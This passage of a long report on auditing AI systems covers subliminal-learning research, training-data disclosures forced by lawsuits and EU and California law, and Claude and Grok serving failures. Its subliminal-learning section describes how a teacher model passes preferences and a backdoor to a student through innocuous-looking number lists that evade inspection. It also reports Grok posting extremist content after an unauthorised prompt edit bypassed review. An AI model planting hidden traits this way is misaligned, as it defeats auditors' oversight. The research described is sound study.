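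Recall also doesn't show where the developer got the book. It could have come from a licensed copy, a pirate library or a website that posted the chapters one by one. Lawsuits have revealed the source for some models.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Even an auditor who obtains the training data may not be able to predict what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat the experiment:

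1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

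The student names cats more often than before, although its training data never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists, then asked it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. But the effect largely depended on Qwen's standard system prompt, which describes the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant. The student had trained with this prompt, and when the researchers removed it before asking the questions, the share was only 12.9 per cent.

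The effect also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters, so they call it an artefact of LoRA.

The more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without LoRA, so LoRA no longer works as a general explanation. Its experiments used base models, though, so Nief and colleagues may still be right about the chat models they tested.

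Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and the student have to be related. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that began training from different random parameters. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions learning to imitate the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. Qwen named dogs in 10.1 per cent of answers before training on lists from a dog-loving OLMo, and in 5.2 per cent afterwards. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. A common origin evidently isn't always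 necessary, though it may make transfer much easier.

Traits other than a harmless liking for wolves can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at the task. The researchers also transferred a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

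An auditor who read these lists of numbers would find nothing suspicious, and counting them would not help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so a count like Girrbach and colleagues' would give the same result for a list that changes a student model and one that doesn't. Their method worked because the gender bias they studied was visible in the captions and images.

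To look for hidden effects, an auditor would have to know which model generated the data, what instructions it was given and which checkpoint was later trained on it. They could then train one copy of that checkpoint on the suspect lists and another on lists the same teacher model generated without the special instructions, and compare them. They would have to test for more than the trait they suspect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model sometimes picks up a related trait, such as a liking for a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own. With a closed model, only the developer or an embedded assessor has the checkpoint needed to run the experiment.

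## Training data disclosed by courts and statutes

A lawsuit can reveal where a developer got its training data, because a US court can order the company to hand over its files. Authors who sued Anthropic learned this way which pirate libraries the company had copied, and when. News organisations suing OpenAI won an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, whether or not anyone has sued.

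### How Anthropic got its books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. Anthropic replied that the copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that covers purposes such as research and criticism. Judge William Alsup ruled on that defence in June 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) traces four sources of books:

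| When | Source | Copies | How Anthropic got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 | Downloaded from a pirate collection |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen) | At least 5 million | Downloaded from a pirate library |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | At least 2 million | Downloaded from a pirate library |
| From 2024 | Printed books | Millions | Bought, cut up and scanned |

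These are counts of the files Anthropic kept. Some evidence suggested that it had downloaded more and then removed duplicates and empty files.

The authors could find their own books because most file names in Books3 identified the book, and Anthropic had downloaded a catalogue for each of the other two libraries, with fields for title, author and ISBN. Bartz's *The Lost Night* was in all three collections, while Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* was only in Books3. A matching title and ISBN are much more reliable evidence than a model's low loss on a passage.

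According to internal messages, Anthropic changed its methods because it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, then bought printed books in bulk, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

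Alsup held that training Claude on the books and scanning the books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over those copies, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) that the agreement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. Martínez-Olguín rejected arguments that the sum was too small, as Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

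The settlement covers far fewer books than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. The libraries contained duplicates, and the settlement includes only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. An estimate of the size of Anthropic's library based on the settlement list would be far too low.

### From the library to the model

A title on the settlement list shows that the book was in a library Anthropic downloaded, but not that any version of Claude trained on it. Anthropic's engineers picked subsets of the library for each model's "data mix", made working copies, removed page numbers and repeated headers, and converted the text into tokens. The District Court's order mentions at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi that Anthropic used for training, but it doesn't identify the books in them or the models trained on them.

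The authors' lawyers briefly had a better record, a spreadsheet from Anthropic showing what went into various data mixes. Anthropic "clawed back" the document, or demanded its return, in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled, and he counted the missing information against Anthropic. The case settled before a trial could make the mixes public.

Anthropic had also run the kind of experiment that an infrastructural inversion needs, comparing the results of training on more books, fewer books and different books. It concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to a first-rate model, and it particularly valued well-edited ones. Outsiders don't know how large the effect was or which abilities improved. They could learn more about Claude's behaviour from those results than from the full list of seven million files.

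Other statements in the order are weaker evidence than the file counts. Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the models had memorised books almost word for word. He also wrote that Claude's filters had kept infringing text from reaching users, which the plaintiffs had not disputed. Yet the 2026 book-extraction study recovered nearly all of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already on sale when he ruled. The researchers were trying to extract the text, so ordinary users may never have seen such output. But because courts seldom test claims that neither side disputes, an auditor shouldn't cite the order as proof that the filters worked.

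### Why most of the evidence stays sealed

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions and question its staff under oath. The public has no part in it. The judge usually signs a protective order, which limits who may read confidential material and bars them from using it outside the case. Often only outside lawyers and approved experts may see the most sensitive files. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another case brought by authors, a 2024 order let the plaintiffs' side inspect training data on a secured computer without an internet connection.

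Most documents that the parties exchange never enter the court's files. A document enters them only if a lawyer attaches it to a motion, and the company can then ask the judge to seal it or black out passages. Judges are more reluctant to seal evidence that bears on a major decision. Outsiders therefore tend to learn most at summary judgment, when the judge considers whether to decide an issue without a trial.

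Secrecy has a practical justification, since a company would fight much harder over every request if its competitors could read the answers. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* probably learned more under these secrecy rules than they would have in a fully public process, but they can't share most of it.

The questions also come from lawyers trying to win a case. In September 2026 a court unsealed OpenAI and Microsoft records in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a message among them in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". The message is relevant to fair use, which depends partly on harm to the market for the original work, but it doesn't show how news articles affect ChatGPT's answers.

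### Twenty million chats

The Times and other news organisations also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs. They hoped to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles for real users, since OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT to produce the examples in the newspaper's complaint. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI keeps, but accepted a sample of 20 million.

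OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. People tell ChatGPT about their health, families and jobs, and the company said 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. She reasoned that the small size of the sample, the removal of those details and the protective order together gave users enough protection. She also found that chats without copied articles could matter to OpenAI's fair-use defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had chosen to send their chats to OpenAI.

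The irrelevant chats are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies an article, because that rate depends on the total number of conversations. If OpenAI's figure is right, the sample contains about 2,000 relevant chats. At the same rate, ten billion chats would contain a million relevant ones, so even a tiny percentage could matter to a publisher.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of making the data it did provide unfit for analysis. These are one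 side's accusations, but if they are true, the failure to disclose the search tools was serious, because the Times's lawyers told the court in 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data themselves.

Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that by November the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a summary judgment ruling. A ruling could make more of the evidence public, whichever side wins.

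### Europe's template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission, which enforces this rule, issued a template in July 2025. It asks for:

- the company, the model, and the types of content it trained on, with the amount of each in broad ranges;
- the names of large public datasets;
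- the web crawlers the developer used, when they collected data, and the top 10 per cent of scraped website domains, ranked by the amount of content;
- whether the developer licensed data, used its customers' data or trained on other models' outputs;
- how it respected copyright holders' requests to opt out, and how it removed illegal content.

Under the Act, the Commission must take account of trade secrets, and the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. The template therefore requires the most detail about material that anyone can find on the web. A developer with commercial licences has to state the types of content they cover, but doesn't have to name its licensing partners, list individual works or reveal the proportions of its data mix.

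The list of domains is the most useful part for an outside auditor. Website owners can check whether their sites are on it, though a listing doesn't show which pages the developer kept after filtering. A site's absence is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, because the developer can leave out the other 90 per cent of domains.

The size ranges are less useful. For text, the options are under a billion tokens, between one billion and 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. If an auditor knew from another source that a model uses a trillion parameters on each token, the top range would imply that training took at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with no upper limit. The middle range would leave the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

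The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, although the model came out in December 2025. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated one day earlier. The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted OpenAI to publish the summaries more than the duty itself did.

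OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This could help someone studying OpenAI's loss chart work out which models came from separate pretraining runs. The documents for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 contain the same statement. But the template covers only earlier models already on the market, so OpenAI could truthfully make the statement about two products that share an unreleased base model.

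The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an auditor can't use it to find out what changed in the training data between releases. The Commission expects developers to update a summary when further training changes it materially, but only the developer knows whether that has happened.

### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that people in the state can use, including free ones. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the 12 topics a developer has to address. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether they were bought or licensed, when the data was collected, how it was cleaned and whether synthetic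 data was used.

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points; ranges allowed for changing datasets |
| Sources | Large public datasets and the top scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for what types of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
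| Individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | None of its own; the state could sue under its unfair competition law |

California's statute requires developers to disclose more than the EU does about where their data came from, but it asks only for a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed that must be. The first disclosures were vague as a result. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's as broad, with little detail about particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their disclosures on these.

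OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company developed its systems on "datasets containing trillions of tokens". The summary shows that OpenAI uses material from its customers and from other models, but it groups data across OpenAI's systems, so an auditor can't tell one model's training from another's. An auditor also can't tell whether "publicly available" means a government archive or a pirate library such as LibGen.

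A token count given only as "trillions" is also too vague to be of much use in estimating training compute. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on two trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ to train on 50 trillion. Only the second amount exceeds the threshold in California's own frontier AI law.

### xAI's case against disclosure

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its training data the next day. In January it asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

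xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. In California, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. xAI says that a rival could use a list of sources to fill the gaps in its own collection. It gives the example of a model trained on legal texts: most developers would go to the courts' own websites, and one that found a less obvious source could gain an advantage. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. Forcing a company to publish a secret destroys its value, xAI argues, and California offers no payment.

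The company also cites the protective order in *Tremblay* as evidence that courts regard training data as secret. That supports its point about commercial value. But the judge let the authors' side see the data, so the order doesn't show that secrecy should always prevail.

xAI's free-speech argument is that the state is compelling it to talk about how it builds Grok. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The company argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details of its training data. It adds that the law is too vague, since it doesn't define "dataset".

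Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but according to PPC Land (2026), xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret without alleging that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. On speech, he thought the law probably regulated commercial information and therefore had to meet the easier test of intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which isn't enough for an injunction.

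xAI appealed. California replied that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It also argued that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers still have to publish summaries in the meantime.

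The Anthropic case partly supports xAI. Anthropic would hardly have tested so many combinations of books if the choice made no difference, and the results could be useful to a competitor. However, AB 2013 doesn't expressly require developers to disclose test results or the proportions of a data mix. xAI's argument is stronger for sources, because a rival could collect the same material. Disclosing other items carries little risk. For example, knowing that a dataset contains personal information gives a competitor almost nothing but is important to someone worried about privacy.

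Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine disclosure rules beyond those for training data, and laws on safety audits might face the same objection.

### Seeing without understanding

Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the essay on Amazon's smart speaker, and the communication scholar Mike Ananny questioned the value of such disclosures in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see a system will understand it, and that once they understand it they can hold somebody responsible. Either assumption can fail. A company can release so much that the important part is hard to find, and readers may have no power to act on what they see. Disclosure may also harm people whose information it exposes. Even a complete view of an algorithm may not explain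 its behaviour, which also depends on the people and institutions around it. Ananny and Crawford therefore want auditors to examine the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the software.

*Bartz* supports their point about power. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. For 482,000 books, the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. An illustrator who recognises a website in a published summary has much less leverage, because neither disclosure law gives them a right to ask about a particular drawing.

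The case also shows that a company can face consequences without the public seeing everything. The authors' lawyers and experts saw the catalogues, which most readers never will. Someone had to look at the files to produce the list of books to pay for.

The evidence on understanding is less favourable to Ananny and Crawford. Outsiders know a lot about where Anthropic got its books but very little about how the books affected Claude, which fits the argument that seeing the parts is not enough. But Anthropic's comparisons of different data mixes could explain some of the effect, and a court could order the company to disclose them. Outsiders' understanding was therefore limited here partly by which records became public.

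Ananny and Crawford's warning about harm applies to the ChatGPT logs. Publishing 20 million private conversations would have been indefensible even with names removed, since people often identify themselves in what they write. Wang and Stein addressed this danger by limiting who could read the logs. Users still had to trust the opposing side's lawyers and experts, with whom they had never agreed to share their conversations.

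For some problems, an auditor only needs to find the material in the training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a warning in a court brief that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has trained on the questions in a test. The researchers who found abuse images through LAION-5B's links could ask for the links' removal without understanding how Stable Diffusion worked.

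But they did need the dataset itself, because a statement that a company uses public data would not have led them to a single image. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break developers' monopoly on information about their systems. This is more plausible for laws that let outsiders check something specific. If the Times is right about OpenAI's search tools, the company could tell an author whether a particular book is in its training data without revealing the rest, but neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires it to do so.

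## Failures that exposed how Claude and Grok were served

Laws and lawsuits about training data provide little information about the deployment layer, where a fault can make a model's answers worse without changing its parameters. Much of the detailed public information about how companies serve Claude and Grok came out after something went wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic explained three faults in the servers that run Claude. xAI had to explain two episodes, in May and July 2025, in which Grok posted extremist claims on the social network X. It began publishing Grok's system prompts after the first episode.

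### What Claude's users noticed

Users began complaining about Claude in August 2025. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post, lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some people suspected Anthropic was quietly lowering quality when demand was high. Their observations were consistent with that theory, but also with a server fault or bad luck. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation.

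A more informative symptom was that some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. A smaller model would reason less well but would rarely switch scripts mid-sentence, so the stray characters suggested a fault in how the server picked tokens. Customers could also have sent the same questions to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Better answers there would have suggested that the model was fine, but wouldn't have shown which part of Anthropic's system had failed.

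Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. On 9 September, the company reported in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it had fixed two bugs, one in Claude Sonnet 4 and the other in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The full engineering postmortem, published on 17 September, described three faults, one of which had also affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions an earlier notice of a 56.5-hour fault in those two models, probably the same one.

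### Three faults under one model name

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the dates and models for each fault:

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | 4 to 12 September |

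The routing fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a window of a million tokens, and its routing software sent ordinary requests to them by mistake. At first this happened to about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers.

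About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower, because each person sends many messages. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who started 45 separate conversations would have had about a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong servers. Routing was also "sticky", meaning later messages in a misrouted conversation usually went to the same place, so one user could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

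The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced the Thai and Chinese characters as well as syntax errors in code.

The third fault was harder to find. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the server usually chooses among the most likely ones. Finding those tokens means comparing probabilities spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. It was supposed to make errors only on unlikely tokens, but a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

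Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent. If the server mistakenly drops "Paris", it has to choose from the remaining 5 per cent, and the user gets a wrong answer even though the model ranked the right one first.

Differences in rounding could also make the most likely token disappear. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, while the compiler converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, 0.412 is larger than 0.409, but a step that rounds to two decimal places would treat them as tied at 0.41. The order of operations also affects rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. A computer returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

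In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug in approximate top-k. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

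Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. McAllister warns that the new method could produce slightly different results for customers who had adjusted the sampling settings. The repair therefore also changed the product while the model name stayed the same.

### Different chips, different reliability

The postmortem revealed that Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three, but each needs its own software. A bug in the TPU compiler can therefore affect only some of a model's users.

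Customers' exposure to the faults also depended on where they bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google's Vertex AI they were below 0.0004 per cent. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 only through Vertex AI in late August would have had almost no chance of detecting the misrouting, and could have wrongly reassured Claude Code users.

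Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, inferred that the long-context servers "presumably" ran a differently trained model. If so, users who asked for Sonnet 4 sometimes got another checkpoint. That is plausible, but different server settings could also have made the answers worse, and Anthropic mentioned in its postmortem only that it had configured the servers for the longer window. Kellogg appreciated the details but considered them the minimum level of transparency and thought Anthropic owed customers more.

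Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it doesn't "typically share this level of technical detail" and had made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Anthropic also insisted in the postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The three faults explain the complaints well without any deliberate reduction in quality, but they can't prove that the company never makes one.

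### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's regular benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token early in an answer may not change the final result. Also, few requests were affected at first. If engineers had sent 1,000 test questions through the normal routing system in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if that had made all eight answers wrong, the score would have fallen by less than a percentage point, within the normal variation of such a test.

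Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce, because they limit which user conversations its engineers can read, particularly when the user hasn't reported them.

The complaints were confusing because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Reports rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent infrastructure changes and didn't suspect a routine load-balancing change. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the systems customers use.

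Outsiders can check parts of this account. A user who saved dated answers from Sonnet 4 could search them for stray Thai and Chinese characters. If Anthropic is right, these should appear mostly between 25 August and 2 September, and answers from Bedrock and Vertex AI should have none from this fault. Outsiders can't check the 16 per cent figure this way, because only Anthropic knows how many requests it received and where it sent them.

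### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints returned the following March. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026), and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the product and this time found no fault in the chips or the routing.

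On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. The company reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn, so Claude continued a task without its record of why it had made earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic thinks the same bug was responsible, because the deletions forced the server to reprocess text it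 would otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with the limits in place, and the company removed them on 20 April.

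InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. This would have made the cause hard to guess, but part of it was visible because Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in the program itself, and anyone could turn it back up. Anthropic also says the changes didn't affect its API, so a developer could have run a similar task there and found that the model still worked well.

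A dated record of complaints could also test Anthropic's explanation. According to Anthropic, from 11 to 15 April none of the three problems should have affected people with an up-to-date version, so complaints should have fallen in those five days and risen again on the 16th. If they didn't, the explanation would be incomplete.

Fortune quotes a user who appreciated the postmortem but didn't trust that Anthropic had found every problem. Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be literally true of the model, but Anthropic had knowingly made the product a little less intelligent by default to make it faster, and the distinction makes little difference to someone using Claude Code.

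### Grok's changed prompt in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, including replies to unrelated questions. Training a new model takes weeks and would be unlikely to make it fixate on one topic overnight, so users had good reason to suspect that somebody had edited the system prompt. Some of Grok's replies attributed the behaviour to an instruction to accept the claim as real, but chatbots can invent such explanations, so the sudden start was better evidence.

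xAI confirmed the general explanation. In a statement that IT-Online reproduces, the company said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It didn't publish the altered text or identify the person who wrote it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, and that the company had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

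xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that in the first prompts it released, the company told Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

Outsiders still struggled to tell how much of Grok's behaviour the May change had affected. Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. In July, a group of US lawmakers wrote to xAI about Grok's antisemitism. They referred to a statement in which xAI blamed the unauthorised change for the Holocaust comment, and asked what had happened to the checks the company promised in May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

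### Grok's faulty code in July 2025

By the time of the letter, Grok had failed again. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users could now look for a cause in the published prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer, guessed on 10 July that the cause was a recent line telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them.

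Two days later xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that an update to "an upstream code path", the software that prepares the model's input, had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was active for 16 hours and accidentally restored retired instructions that made Grok more likely to echo users' extremist posts.

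One of those instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts, and no reader of the repository could have found the instructions that xAI blamed. His guess, based on what xAI had published, was plausible and close in subject, but he had probably identified the wrong text.

xAI also said that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's comments that same day fit poorly with this. Maginative quotes a post in which he says he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Willison relays a similar objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism.

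These explanations are compatible. The code update can explain why the posts started on a particular night, and Grok's training and weak safeguards can explain why a few sentences had such an extreme effect. Outsiders could try to separate the two by giving several models the same instructions and the same posts from X, then comparing the replies. This test would be rough because they have only fragments of the instructions.

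Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, soon had a related problem that was easier to diagnose. When asked for its opinion on a controversial topic, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. Users could see the search terms, including "from:elonmusk", so they identified the behaviour before xAI explained it. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for its maker's. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme in reports of the earlier failure, and repeated it. xAI added lines to the prompt to stop both behaviours and published those lines.

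### Whether the published prompts are in use

Willison concluded in July 2025 that xAI was updating its repository by hand and this was "clearly not adequate". He suggested that the company publish each prompt automatically when it is deployed. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as regularly releasing its prompts. The repository included prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the Grok bot on X, as well as text that xAI adds to API requests.

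The updates then seem to have stopped. In late May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the last change as six months earlier and rated its maintainers "inactive". The public copies were probably out of date by then, since xAI had often adjusted Grok within days of a complaint, though it may have left those prompts unchanged. In April Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, which would be wrong if xAI's repository had been current. Willison doesn't mention the repository.

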